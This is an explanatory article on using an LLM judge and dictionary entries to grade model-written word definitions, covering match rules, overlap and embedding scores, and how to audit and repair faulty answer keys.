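# Grading explanations of word meanings with an LLM judge and a dictionary

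## How a judge model grades an explanation of a word

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own. When asked what a word means, it nearly always gives a definition, right or wrong. To find out how often the definitions are right, researchers can give each one to a second language model, along with the entry from a published dictionary, and have the second model pass or fail it. They have used this method on dialect words, internet slang and ordinary vocabulary. Researchers call the general practice of having one model grade another's work "LLM-as-a-judge".

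The *tested model* is the model whose vocabulary is being tested, and the *answer* is its explanation of the word. The *reference* is the dictionary text. The *judge* is the model that compares the answer with the reference and gives the verdict.

People could grade the explanations instead, and Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) still call human evaluation the gold standard in *Judging the Judges*. But human grading is slow and expensive. Even a modest study of one local dialect, testing 12 models on 1,851 words, produces more than 22,000 answers.

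### One word from question to score

In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) ran a test of exactly that size on Meenzerisch, the dialect of the German city of Mainz. Their references come from Karl Schramm's 1966 dictionary. For the headword (the word that a dictionary entry explains) *Schimmes*, the reference is one Standard German word, *Hunger*, which means the same as in English.

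The tested model receives an instruction to write exactly one short definition of the word. The definition should give the meaning current in Mainz but in Standard German, without examples or alternative meanings. There is no sample sentence, so the model has only the spelling and the mention of Mainz to go on. Suppose it writes "a strong need to eat". (This answer is invented, like the others for *Schimmes* below.)

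The judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, gets two texts: "a strong need to eat" as definition A and "Hunger" as definition B. Its prompt doesn't include the word *Schimmes*, so the task requires no knowledge of Meenzerisch, only a decision on whether two pieces of Standard German mean the same thing. The prompt instructs the judge to allow for synonyms, rewording and differences of style, and to reply with a single word, either GLEICH (same) or UNTERSCHIEDLICH (different). Here the correct reply is GLEICH. It would be UNTERSCHIEDLICH if the tested model had written "mould on old food", based on the similar-looking German word *Schimmel*.

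Some entries list several meanings. *Schlobb*, for instance, can mean a bow or a knot. The judge is instructed to pass an explanation that matches any one of the listed meanings.

The final score is accuracy, the number of passes divided by the number of answers. The best model tested in the Mainz study reached 6.27 percent, with 116 passes for 1,851 words.

### What the reference contains

The reference definition of *hunger* is unusually simple. A textbook definition gives a general class, which lexicographers call the genus, and the features that distinguish the word from the rest of its class, called the differentiae. *Categorization of Semantic Roles for Dictionary Definitions* (2018) illustrates this with Aristotle's definition of a human as a rational animal, where "animal" is the class and "rational" is the distinguishing feature. Many definitions also include incidental properties,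 which are true of the thing but not needed to tell it apart.

Dictionaries differ a lot in how closely they keep to this form. In *Definition Modeling*, Noraset, Liang and colleagues (2016) hand-labelled 680 definitions of 100 randomly chosen words. In WordNet, a lexical database widely used in computing, 85 percent of the definitions gave the class and then the features, as in "to divide into thin plates" for *laminate*. In GCIDE, a free English dictionary, only 50 percent did, and another 32 percent were bare synonyms, against 1 percent in WordNet. So a tested model that always answers in full phrases will look more like WordNet than GCIDE, even when its answers match the meanings in both equally well.

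A dictionary can define a word with just a synonym. Merriam-Webster's *Cross-References*, part of the publisher's guide to its dictionary, gives the example of *garbanzo*, whose entry is only the word "chickpea" in small capitals. The capitals mean that the reader should look up the definition at *chickpea*. Other cross-references only point to a different form of the word, as the entry for *calves* points to *calf*. A judge model given only the *calves* entry has no meaning to compare an answer with.

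Longer entries number their senses and divide them further with letters. Merriam-Webster's *Definitions* explains that the senses are listed in historical order, so sense 1 is the oldest known use in English rather than the most common or most important one.

Some words have no ordinary definition. The entry for *gosh* is a usage note, "used as a mild oath to express surprise", because, as Merriam-Webster's *Usage Labels* explains, most interjections express a feeling and have no other meaning to paraphrase. Labels such as *archaic*, *slang* or *chiefly Scottish* show who uses a word and when. Words can also be defined by example. The guidelines for a Japanese learner's dictionary in *Towards Automated Lexicography* (Ide, Nohejl and colleagues, 2026) allow a sentence explaining *weather* to list sun, rain and clouds.

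An answer and a reference can therefore agree in meaning even when one is a sentence and the other is a synonym, a list or a note about usage. Any automatic comparison has to allow for these differences in form.

### Why shared words are a poor test

The crudest comparison is exact matching, which passes an answer only if it is identical to the reference. This is reasonable when very few answers could be right. Bui and colleagues used it for the reverse task, giving a model the Standard German meaning and asking for the Mainz word. Exact matching is nearly useless for definitions, because two phrases can express the same meaning without sharing a word, as "a strong need to eat" and "hunger" do.

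A looser rule passes any answer that contains the reference. Thakur and colleagues used both rules as baselines on trivia questions, where the references are short names and facts. The looser rule allows extra words in an answer, but it would also pass the wrong answer "thirst, not hunger" for *Schimmes*.

Overlap scores give partial credit instead. The best known is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed in 2002 as a quick substitute for human evaluation of machine translation. BLEU takes the runs of one, two, three and four words in the answer and works out what share of each also occurs in the reference. Call these shares $p_1$ to $p_4$. The score is

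$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is a penalty that lowers the score of answers shorter than the reference and is otherwise 1.

An invented entry shows what goes wrong. Let the reference for *drizzle* be "light rain that falls in very fine drops", and compare two answers:

- "a weak shower of tiny water droplets", which is right, shares no word with the reference and scores 0.
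- "light snow that falls in very fine flakes", which is wrong, shares 6 of its 8 single words, 4 of its 7 pairs, 3 of its 6 triples and 2 of its 5 runs of four. It scores 0.54.

BLEU ranks the wrong answer far above the right one. The error is in the two words that differ, *snow* and *flakes*, but BLEU gives them the same weight as *that* and *in*. This matters less in translation, because users average the score over many sentences and a good translation tends to reuse much of the reference's wording. A definition is short, and there are many good ways to write it.

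### What embeddings add

A newer family of scores tries to compare meanings instead of spellings. It relies on embeddings: lists of numbers that a language model computes for a word or a sentence, so that texts which occur in similar contexts get similar lists. If $u$ and $v$ are the embeddings of two texts, the usual measure of their closeness is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

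which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

SBERT, a widely used embedding model, turns a whole sentence into one list of numbers. *BERTScore* (2019) introduced a finer-grained method that computes an embedding for every word in its context, pairs each word with its closest counterpart in the other text, and averages the similarities. Either method can give credit for "droplets" where the reference has "drops". Kazakouskaya, Mickus and Siewert (2025), in *Adapting Definition Modeling for New Languages*, point out that the score is only as good as the embeddings, which may be poor for a language with little text to learn from, such as Belarusian, the language they studied.

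A deeper problem, which better training data may not fix, is that words can occur in the same contexts without meaning the same thing. People write about *hot* and *cold* in much the same sentences, and about *cats* and *dogs*, so *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a paper on building a Turkish synonym graph, warns that such pairs can look as similar as true synonyms. Negation causes a similar problem, which *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes to defining similarity mainly by topic, since a sentence and its negation have the same topic.

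*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants for Fulbright scholars that differ only in that one has "may be available" and the other "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. This is a single example, and a "not" is a tiny part of a sentence that long. It would probably weigh more in a four-word definition (the median length in the Mainz dictionary), but the trouble with *hot* and *cold* doesn't depend on length.

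Real errors in definitions are often of this kind. For example, one Belarusian verb means to act as the banker in a card game, but a model that Kazakouskaya and colleagues trained defined it as joining a bank. This definition is wrong, even though it has the right word class and is related to banks.

The best early use of embeddings on this problem was to choose which definitions to check by hand. In *Word Definitions from Large Language Models*, Pham, Wong and colleagues (2023) collected definitions of 2,512 words from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, and from WordNet, Merriam-Webster and Dictionary.com. They measured the distances between definitions with SBERT, then read the GPT-4 and Merriam-Webster definitions of the 50 words for which those two sources were furthest apart. For two of the words, GPT-4 replied that it did not know them. The researchers judged 47 of the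 other 48 definitions similar to the dictionary's. The exception was *Acton*, which GPT-4 defined as a place and Merriam-Webster as a person.

This result reflects well on GPT-4 but less well on the distances, since only one of the 50 most distant pairs in the collection was a real mismatch. Distance also seems to reflect style. GPT-4 wrote longer definitions than GPT-3.5, and they were closer to Dictionary.com, which has the longest entries of the three, and further from WordNet, which has the shortest. A search among the most distant pairs also misses wrong answers that happen to lie close to the reference, such as the snow definition of *drizzle*.

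Someone also has to choose a cutoff for a similarity score, and no cutoff works for every word when *cold* can score as well as a synonym for *hot*. A judge model is asked directly whether two definitions mean the same thing, so it can, in principle, accept a correct definition that is worded differently and reject a wrong one that is worded similarly. *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content* (2025), a study of Chinese internet slang, reported BLEU and BERTScore because they are standard for generated definitions, but added grading by people and language models on the grounds that surface similarity easily misleads the standard scores.

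### What a verdict can get wrong

A judge model also makes mistakes. A mistake here is a verdict that differs from the verdict of careful human graders. Comparing the two verdicts places each answer in one of four categories.

| | Judge passes the answer | Judge fails the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Graders accept it** ("a strong need to eat") | right pass | false failure |
| **Graders reject it** ("mould on old food") | false pass | right failure |

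The accuracy that a study reports is the share of explanations that the judge passes, rightly or wrongly. The model's true accuracy is the share of explanations that are correct, including those the judge wrongly fails. The two figures are equal whenever the judge wrongly passes as many explanations as it wrongly fails, even if it makes many errors of both kinds. A score can therefore be correct while many of the verdicts behind it are wrong, which is fine for ranking models but bad for finding out which words a model got wrong.

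Even with a perfect judge, the score would not measure vocabulary alone. *Bitzelwasser*, Mainz dialect for carbonated mineral water, ends in *Wasser*, so a model has a fair chance of explaining it correctly even if the word was not in its training data. A pass for *Schlobb* shows only that the model can give one of the listed senses, because the prompt forbids it to give more than one.

The dictionary may also be incomplete or divide a word's meanings differently. Merriam-Webster's entry for the adjective *picked* gives only the sense "choice, prime". The sense in "picked fruit" is under the verb *pick*, because the editors avoid defining the same meaning twice. A tested model that explains *picked* as "gathered by plucking" is correct but will fail against the adjective entry. Ide and colleagues make a related point with *money*, which one learner's dictionary covers with a single definition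 about coins and banknotes, while another separates the coins and notes from what a person earns and spends. Both dictionaries are correct, but an answer that matches one may only partly match the other.

The judge is responsible only for comparing the explanation with the reference. If it compared GPT-4's answer for *Acton* with the Merriam-Webster entry, "different" would be the correct verdict, even though there are places called Acton and GPT-4 had made no factual error. Human graders using the same entry would also fail the answer, so their agreement with the judge would not reveal the gap in the dictionary.

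## Preparing the dictionary entries used as the answer key

Faults in the references, like the gap in the *Acton* entry, are best found in a separate step before grading starts. A printed entry also needs a fair amount of work before it can serve as a reference, and that work introduces new errors.

### Choosing a dictionary

Japanese has many dictionaries, but Ide and colleagues rejected the two obvious free sources when they needed references for their learner's dictionary project. They found that the Japanese WordNet often splits meanings too finely, and that Wiktionary, which volunteers write, lacks some essential senses. Its entry for the verb 向き合う ("to face"), for example, left out the sense of tackling a problem. So they built their own dataset, D3J, with 325 headwords and 546 senses. One of the researchers wrote the definitions, consulting several existing dictionaries, and a professional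 lexicographer corrected them.

They later scored Wiktionary against D3J, using GPT-5.5 as the judge. Wiktionary covered 94.8 percent of the senses in D3J, but only 72.3 percent of its definitions described a sense that D3J lists. The other definitions may still be correct, since D3J by design omits senses that most Japanese speakers no longer know. But if the judge passes an answer that matches any listed sense, a dictionary with more senses gives the tested model more ways to pass.

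Dictionaries from established publishers vary in quality too. In *Multilingual Definition Modeling*, Marrese-Taylor, Shimomoto and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to rate published definitions of words with only one listed meaning. The scale ran from 1, for a completely wrong or empty definition, to 5, for a correct one with no imprecision.

| Dictionary | Language | Mean rating | Pairs of raters giving the same score |
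|---|---|---|---|
| Larousse | French | 4.97 | 96.5% |
| Oxford | English | 4.93 | one rater |
| Royal Spanish Academy | Spanish | 4.57 | 60.0% |
| Duden | German | 3.83 | one rater |
| Dicio | Portuguese | 2.97 | 35.5% |

Each language had its own raters, so some of the spread in scores may come from the raters rather than the dictionaries. The Portuguese raters ranked the definitions in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.92) but rarely gave the same score, which suggests that some were stricter than others. Still, a mean score below 3 is a good reason to read some of a dictionary's entries before relying on it.

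The raters also complained that the dictionaries often gave just a synonym. A synonym can be a good reference for a judge, as *Hunger* is for *Schimmes*, but it causes problems when it has several meanings. For example, the Mainz dictionary explains *Schlobb* as *Schleife*, a German word that can mean a bow or a loop. A judge that isn't given the headword can't tell which meaning is intended, and might wrongly accept "a bend in a river".

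The language of the definitions in old dictionaries also ages. *Vision-Enabled LLMs in Historical Lexicography* (Jürviste and Jakobson, 2025) cites a 1732 dictionary that translates the Estonian *kaarlad* (cloudberries) as *Schelbeere*, a German word that is now obsolete. The study tested whether a language model could modernize such entries, given the matching entries from other dictionaries of the period as context. On 342 entries from a 1648 dictionary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied correct modern forms and meanings for 81 percent. Another 11 percent needed minor editing, and 8 percent needed a complete rewrite. This saves an editor a lot of time, but the unedited output would leave far too many errors in an answer key.

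New words usually appear on websites long before they appear in a conventional dictionary. In *CNEO-BENCH*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected definitions of Chinese internet expressions, about half of them from two community-run sites. They merged duplicates, automatically checked that each entry had a coherent definition, and searched for each expression on the social platform RedNote. They removed the 158 expressions with fewer than five posts, which left 4,759. Passing this filter shows that people use an expression, but not that they use it in the sense the website gives.

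### From the printed page to a definition

Bui and colleagues turned Schramm's 1966 book into data in five steps:

1. They photographed the pages.
2. A commercial app converted the images to text.
3. They corrected the text by hand for about four hours, mostly restoring missing line breaks, since the book marks each new word only by starting a new line.
4. A short program picked out the headword on each line.
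5. A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, copied the definition out of the rest of the line.

The prompt for the last step contained six worked examples and an instruction not to change the original wording. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, then removed stray hyphens and similar artifacts.

The Mainz book has a simple layout. Most of the 30 dictionaries sampled in *MUDIDI* (Setiawan, Khishigsuren and colleagues, 2026) are harder to work with because of several scripts on one page, dense abbreviations, multiple columns or their own systems of symbols. Indentation often shows whether a line starts a new entry or continues the previous one, and a plain transcript loses it. *MUDIDI* therefore first transcribes the page and then, with the page image still available, sorts the text into labelled fields such as headword, sense number, example and cross-reference. Separating these stages makes it possible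 to tell whether an error came from misreading a letter or misunderstanding an entry. Setiawan and colleagues also found that giving the model the dictionary's introduction, which explains the abbreviations and layout, can help.

Old type and unfamiliar spelling make extraction much less reliable. When Jürviste and Jakobson had a language model read the 1732 dictionary, which is in Gothic type, it converted only 41 percent of the headword entries into structured data without error. Current models would probably do better.

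An answer key can be wrong even when its source is correct. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), a study of other kinds of test questions, includes an item whose original solution clearly gives 6, but the processed answer key contains something else.

### Senses, notes and cross-references

The Mainz extraction prompt had a rule for each common complication. If an entry gave several meanings, the model had to number them and put each on its own line. A judge needs this separation to apply a rule about multiple meanings. The Mainz entries have 1.37 meanings on average and the D3J entries 1.68.

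Sometimes the senses belong to different words with the same spelling. The Japanese character 金 means "money" when read *kane* and "gold" when read *kin*. A model given only the spelling could correctly explain a different word from the one being tested, so Ide and colleagues stored the reading and part of speech with each headword and gave both to the model.

Labels, example sentences and lists of similar words had to be removed from the entries because the judge might treat them as part of the meaning. A usage note had to stay if it was the whole entry, as with *gosh*, because removing it would leave nothing to compare the explanation with.

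The model had to write "[SEE]" and the other word if an entry only referred to another word, and "No definition" if it had no definition. The researchers then removed 120 of the 2,471 extracted pairs because their definitions were missing or invalid, leaving 2,351. A marker like "[SEE]" lets a program easily find the cross-references and copy in the definition from the target entry, though a person may need to pick the right sense if the target has several. If a cross-reference stays in the key, like the one from *calves* to *calf*, every model tested automatically fails that word.

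### Auditing a sample by hand

One of the Mainz researchers, a native speaker of Standard German, compared 100 randomly chosen entries with the book. Six had major errors, where the extracted text did not match the intended definition. Another 12 had minor errors, where the text included redundant or irrelevant material, such as a leftover label *Bildwort* ("figurative word").

A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. With 6 errors in 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for the whole dictionary's error rate is about 3 to 12 percent, or roughly 65 to 290 of the 2,351 entries. Checking 400 entries and finding the same rate would narrow the interval to 4 to 9 percent.

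Ide and colleagues asked four native speakers to grade generated definitions of 100 headwords from D3J and to report any reference that interfered with fair grading, for instance because it lacked a widely used sense. They found 4 faulty references this way, even though a lexicographer had already reviewed the whole dataset.

The two rates measure different things, although they look similar. The Mainz auditor checked whether the data matched the book, so would have accepted an accurate copy of a bad definition. The Japanese graders checked the references against their own knowledge of the language. An answer key taken from a printed dictionary can contain both copying errors and bad definitions, and finding the bad definitions in a dialect dictionary requires someone who speaks the dialect.

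### Testing the key with people who know the words

Another way to test a key is to give the judge answers that ought to pass. Zhao and colleagues asked three native Mandarin speakers who know Chinese internet language to write their own definitions. The researchers drew 100 expressions from each of the larger categories in their collection and used every expression in the small ones, for a total of 710. The writers saw each expression alone, without its reference or a sample sentence, just as the tested models had. The same judge then graded their definitions with the same prompt.

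It passed 85.63 percent. The best model, Kimi-K2.5, scored 67.74 percent on the full collection. This comparison slightly favors the people, because the small categories count for more in their sample. Weighting each category by its share of the full collection lowers the human figure to about 83 percent.

Roughly one in seven definitions by native speakers failed, often because the writer didn't know the expression, which is not a problem with the answer key. But among borrowings from other languages, where the pass rate was 80 percent, Zhao and colleagues found that several definitions failed because they gave the right meaning without saying where the expression came from. One writer correctly explained 哈基米 (*hajimi*) as "cat" but failed for not mentioning that the word comes from Japanese.

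Whether that is a mistake depends on what the test is for. The researchers wanted a definition to give both meaning and origin, and had told their human graders so. For a test of meaning alone, the origin is unnecessary text in the reference, like the leftover labels in the Mainz data, but unlike those labels, it is known to have made correct explanations fail.

The researchers don't say how many definitions failed for this reason. Even if this reason explained every failure among the 100 borrowings, accepting those definitions would raise the overall human score only to 88.5 percent. Most of the shortfall must have other causes, so a pass rate from this kind of test is not a clean measure of the key's quality. It would be cleaner if the writers marked the expressions they didn't know, so the researchers could set those aside and read the remaining failures one by one.

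### What faulty references do to a score

Suppose a share $e$ of the references is wrong, and a model truly knows a share $a$ of the words. Suppose also that the judge makes no mistakes of its own and always follows the reference (judges sometimes override one they disbelieve), that a right answer never matches a wrong reference, and that a wrong answer never matches any. If the faults are spread evenly over known and unknown words, the model's score is

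$$S = a(1-e)$$

and it loses $a \times e$. Since only correct answers can lose a pass, the loss grows with the model's knowledge. With the Mainz rate of major errors, $e = 0.06$, the results are:

| Words the model truly knows | Score | Points lost | Share of failures caused by the references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5.6% | 0.4 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 47.0% | 3.0 | 6% |
| 90% | 84.6% | 5.4 | 35% |
| 98% | 92.1% | 5.9 | 75% |
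| 100% | 94.0% | 6.0 | 100% |

Extraction errors therefore barely affect the main Mainz result. Correcting for them would raise the best model's score from 6.27 percent to 6.7 percent, or to 7.2 percent if the real error rate were at the top of the confidence interval. The same model scored 91.69 percent on English words with an English dictionary, and no plausible number of extraction errors could explain that gap.

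If a strong model truly knows 98 percent of the words, three out of four of its failures come from errors in the answer key, so the list of failed words mostly shows flaws in the dictionary entries rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. Other tests already have this problem. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that on several well-known benchmarks, including the school mathematics test GSM8K, the share of mislabelled or badly written questions was larger than the error rate reported for the best models.

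The effect of the minor errors is harder to estimate because it depends on how the judge treats them. A stray label doesn't affect the score if the judge ignores it. But if the judge treated every such label as a required part of the meaning, it would mark correct answers wrong for all 18 percent of the Mainz entries that contain an error, and a perfect model would score 82 percent.

Missing alternatives work in the same direction and may be more common than outright errors. The best figures come from factual questions rather than dictionaries. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) checked the lists of accepted answers for 52 questions. They found 38 lists acceptable and 11 partly wrong, and could not settle the other 3. They also had people look up the facts for a separate set of answers, and estimated that about 30 percent of those marked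 wrong by comparison with the reference answers were right, while only about 4 percent of those marked right were wrong.

Some faults raise a score instead. A vague reference such as "a kind of plant" could lead the judge to accept many wrong answers, and a surplus sense gives the model an extra chance to match. If a tested model has learned a word from the same faulty website that supplied the reference, its wrong answer will match the reference. The formula also assumes that faults are spread evenly, but long entries with many senses are probably harder both to extract and to answer.

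### Finding the faulty references

Reading every entry is rarely practical, but the tested models' own answers can show where to look. A simple filter is to collect the words that every strong model fails. In the Chinese collection, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 all failed on 1,058 expressions, 22 percent of the total. Zhao and colleagues used these to study what the models don't know. When they added three sample sentences to the prompt, each model got between 53 and 67 percent of them right. The expressions that still fail with that much help would be a sensible place to start checking references. (The recovered ones aren't proved sound, because a language model had written the sample sentences from the reference definitions.)

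This filter is useless when the models can explain almost none of the words. In the Mainz test, even the best model failed on 94 percent of the words, so the filter would flag nearly every dictionary entry as suspect.

Agreement among the models is a better clue. If four models independently explain a word in the same way and the entry has something else, either the entry is wrong or the models share a misconception. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* relied on a similar expectation that strong models will often disagree with a wrong key, and that a badly written question will make them disagree with each other. For definitions, a judge can separate these cases by comparing the models' answers with one another, without the reference.

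Models share misconceptions often enough that when they agree on an answer that differs from the key, someone has to check each case. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found 134 of 1,500 questions in a multiple-choice test about images where all the usable answers agreed on an option other than the official one. But when two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64 to 74 percent of cases, against about 26 percent by chance. Agreement on a definition should mean more, because free-text explanations leave more room to differ, but several models could still easily connect *Schimmes* with *Schimmel* and agree on "mould".

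When many models have answered the same questions, statistics can help find errors in the answer key. Item response theory, a method from exam design, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, so it can identify questions that able test-takers fail unexpectedly often. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied it to the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks, none of them about definitions. Of the items they flagged, 81 percent were mislabelled or had no objective answer, compared with 3 percent of the others. A dialect study with 12 weak models provides much less evidence for this method to use.

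All these methods miss a faulty reference that the models happen to agree with, so they can't replace the random audit. They also flag some entries whose references are sound. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorted apparent failures by cause: the model was wrong, the grader rejected a correct answer, or the question or its reference was defective. The same sorting works for definitions, and only defective references require a change to the key.

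### Repairing, dropping and adding

If the dictionary is right but the extraction went wrong, the error is easy to fix by copying the definition again from the page. If the dictionary itself is wrong or out of date, the correction needs other evidence, such as a second dictionary or a native speaker. Ide and colleagues excluded their four faulty references when testing the judge, then corrected them and kept the words in D3J.

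It makes sense to drop a word when nobody can establish its meaning or when its entry is too unclear to repair. Dropping words just because the models fail them would invalidate the test by raising scores without any improvement in the models. For example, removing the 1,058 words that the models jointly failed in the Chinese collection would raise Kimi-K2.5's score from 67.74 to about 87 percent.

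Adding accepted alternatives fixes a reference that is correct but incomplete. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* describes a question whose official answer was Ghana. The list of accepted answers lacked Ivory Coast, although the question named no period for which Ghana would be the right choice. In a dictionary key, the addition might be a missing sense or a modern word beside an obsolete one. The *hajimi* entry instead needs its origin stored separately from its meaning, so that the judge can treat the origin as optional.

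Correcting the answer key can introduce bias. People who check only failed answers will find only the faults that lowered a model's score, so each correction will raise scores. Checking a random sample of passed answers as well would reveal entries that are too vague or too permissive. It also helps if the checker doesn't know which model gave which answer. After any change to the key, every model needs to be graded again, including those whose answers nobody questioned.

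## Setting the rule for a match and writing the judge's prompt

Even with a sound answer key, two careful people can disagree about whether an answer matches it. For example, the Mainz dictionary defines *Rachebutzer* as sour wine. The answer "wine" names the right drink but leaves out the sourness that distinguishes the word. "Bad wine" is closer, and "vinegar" is further off, although vinegar is sour and comes from wine. The purpose of the test determines which of these should pass. "Wine" could be enough for someone who only wants to follow a carnival speech, but not for a lexicographer who has to publish a definition.

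Researchers therefore have to decide what "same meaning" covers before grading starts, and write that rule into the judge's prompt. Otherwise the judge will grade case by case, and may treat similar answers differently. If researchers choose the rule after seeing the scores, they may drift towards one that gives the result they hoped for. Readers also need to know the rule when they compare scores. The Chinese and Mainz studies, for instance, used different rules as well as different words.

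### Four pass-or-fail rules

In the Mainz study, one matching sense is enough for a pass, and Bui and colleagues fail an answer only when its meaning differs substantially. This leaves it unclear how to grade answers that are neither the same nor substantially different, such as "wine" for *Rachebutzer*. Passing on a single sense is reasonable here because the tested models had to give exactly one meaning. It would be a poor rule if models could list any number of meanings, since a model could make ten guesses and pass on one.

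Zhao and colleagues let their models write a sentence or two, optionally with usage notes and an example. An answer passes if its core meaning agrees with the reference, even if it is slightly simplified. It fails if a key part of the meaning is missing, or if one part is right but another contains a clear error. An answer that explains the meaning correctly can therefore fail because of a wrong usage note.

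The judge's prompt contains nothing about a word's origin. The judge presumably failed the definition of *hajimi* as "cat" because the reference gave the Japanese origin and the judge treated that origin as a key part. The researchers warn that, for other expressions, the judge may pass an explanation that leaves out the source form. One more sentence in the prompt would have given the judge an explicit rule on whether an explanation must include the origin.

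Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) used a looser rule in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, which measures how often models carry the meanings of English words over into other languages. They had a model translate 100 English words with many senses into nine languages, then asked the tested models for five meanings of each translation. The judge compared each meaning with the dictionary text and marked it true or false, and was told to answer true if it was close.

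The prompt doesn't define "close", so a judge could accept errors the researchers wanted to count. In one of the study's examples, Llama 3.1 8B explained the French *cravate*, a necktie, as a thin cord, apparently by way of the English word *tie*. A judge could reasonably call the two meanings close, since both are long, thin things that people tie. The demand for five meanings also affects the score, because even a perfect model must repeat itself or invent something when a word has only two senses. Badanin and colleagues therefore use the error rate to compare models and not as an absolute measure.

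The loosest rule comes from outside lexicography. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe features, patterns in a model's internal activity that ideally correspond to one idea each. Their judge compares each description with an existing one and answers YES if the two are synonyms, overlap strongly or have a strong direct association, or if one is broader or narrower than the other. It answers NO only if they are unrelated. Under this rule, "wine" matches "sour wine", "vinegar" probably does too, and "cold" might match "hot".

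Such leniency is easier to defend when the references are themselves rough guesses, as they are in this study. One reference reads "describing bad or unpleasant things", but the feature responds most strongly to the word *nasty*. The new description is "nasty", and a strict rule would mark it wrong even though it is more accurate. A published dictionary entry is usually more reliable than these references, so there is less reason to accept a description that is only close in meaning.

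### Counting senses instead of passing answers

Ide and colleagues had models write whole dictionary entries. An entry can contain several senses, so a single pass or fail would have hidden a lot. Their judge gives each headword four scores, each from 0 to 100.

- *Precision* is the share of the answer's senses that the reference covers.
- *Recall* is the share of the reference's senses that the answer covers.
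- *Sense specificity* is the share of the answer's senses that remain after the judge merges those with closely overlapping meanings.
- *Guideline compliance* is the share of the answer's definitions that follow the project's style guide.

Suppose an answer has $n$ senses, of which the reference covers $c$, and $k$ distinct senses remain after merging. The reference has $m$ senses, of which the answer covers $d$. Then

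$$\text{precision} = 100\,\frac{c}{n}, \qquad \text{recall} = 100\,\frac{d}{m}, \qquad \text{specificity} = 100\,\frac{k}{n}$$

Precision falls when a model adds a wrong sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "not worrying about small things" among the senses of 大きい ("big"). The researchers suspect that it confused the word with 広い ("broad"), since Japanese describes a tolerant person as having a broad heart. If one correct sense were enough for a pass, this mistake would go unnoticed. Precision also shows when a model achieves high recall by listing many senses. With no sample entries in its prompt, GPT-5.5 covered 98.6 percent of the reference senses, but only 85.0 percent of the senses it listed were in the reference.

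The specificity score is lower when an answer presents one sense as two. The rubric (the scoring instructions for a criterion) illustrates this with two definitions of 穴 ("hole"). One describes an empty space in an object or surface, and the other describes a small opening for passing a needle. The judge should merge them, so an answer with only these two definitions gets a specificity of 50. A check like this would also suit the five-meanings task, where a model can reach five by rewording a correct sense.

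Guideline compliance measures only style, such as the correct use of parentheses and usage notes. It matters to a publisher but is weak evidence of whether a model knows a word. Ide and colleagues average it with the other three scores. Adding five sample entries to Claude Sonnet 4.6's prompt raised that average from 89.0 to 93.5, but about 4.2 of the 4.5 points came from better compliance, and recall fell slightly. A study of word knowledge should leave compliance out of its average.

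The rubrics for precision and recall instruct the judge not to require one-to-one matching, because dictionaries can divide the same word's meaning differently. For *money*, the *Cambridge Learner's Dictionary* has a single definition, coins or banknotes, while the *Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary* has two, one for earnings and one for coins and notes. If the reference is the Cambridge definition and a model gives the two Oxford ones, only one of them can match under one-to-one matching, so precision is at most 50, even though both come from a respected dictionary. If both can match, precision can reach 100. With the dictionaries swapped, one-to-one matching limits recall in the same way.

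Allowing two definitions to match one doesn't guarantee full marks, because the judge still has to decide what each definition covers. A strict judge could object that wages in a bank account are neither coins nor banknotes, and leave the score at 50.

### One entry under each rule

The entry for *Schlobb* shows how much a grade depends on the rule. Bui and colleagues print only its first two senses, bow and knot, so this example treats those two as the whole entry. Three hypothetical models answer "knot", "something tied" and "bow, also a noose". The grades in the table follow the most natural reading of each rule and are not the output of a real judge.

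| Rule | "knot" | "something tied" | "bow, also a noose" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bui and colleagues: matches any one sense | pass | fail | pass |
| Zhao and colleagues: core meaning, no clear error | pass | fail | fail |
| Badanin and colleagues: close | pass | pass | "bow" true, "noose" false |
| Meng and colleagues: related | pass | pass | pass |
| Ide and colleagues: precision | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Ide and colleagues: recall | 50 | 0 | 50 |

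The same three answers score 67 percent under the Mainz rule, 33 percent under the Chinese rule and 100 percent under the rule from *SAEVerbalizer*.

"Knot" passes under every rule, although a judge following the Chinese rule could treat "bow" as a key meaning and fail it. Its recall of 50 correctly shows that one sense is missing. But if the instructions had allowed only one meaning, as in Mainz, 50 would have been the highest possible recall, and the score would partly have measured the instructions. Recall is therefore a fair score only when the instructions allow the tested model to list every sense it can.

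Under the Mainz rule, the explanation "Bow, also a noose" passes only if the judge ignores the extra sense, "noose". The judge's prompt has no instruction for extra senses because the tested models weren't supposed to give any. Models don't always follow instructions, so the judge's prompt should cover extra senses anyway.

"Something tied" is the hardest of the three. It is true of every bow and every knot, but also of a parcel or a shoe. Because Ide and colleagues don't require one-to-one matching, a judge could decide that this one phrase covers both senses and award 100 for precision and recall. But in their description of the criteria, a very vague sense counts as not covered and lowers precision. The precision rubric doesn't include this rule. Adding it would stop the score for an answer like this from swinging between 0 and 100.

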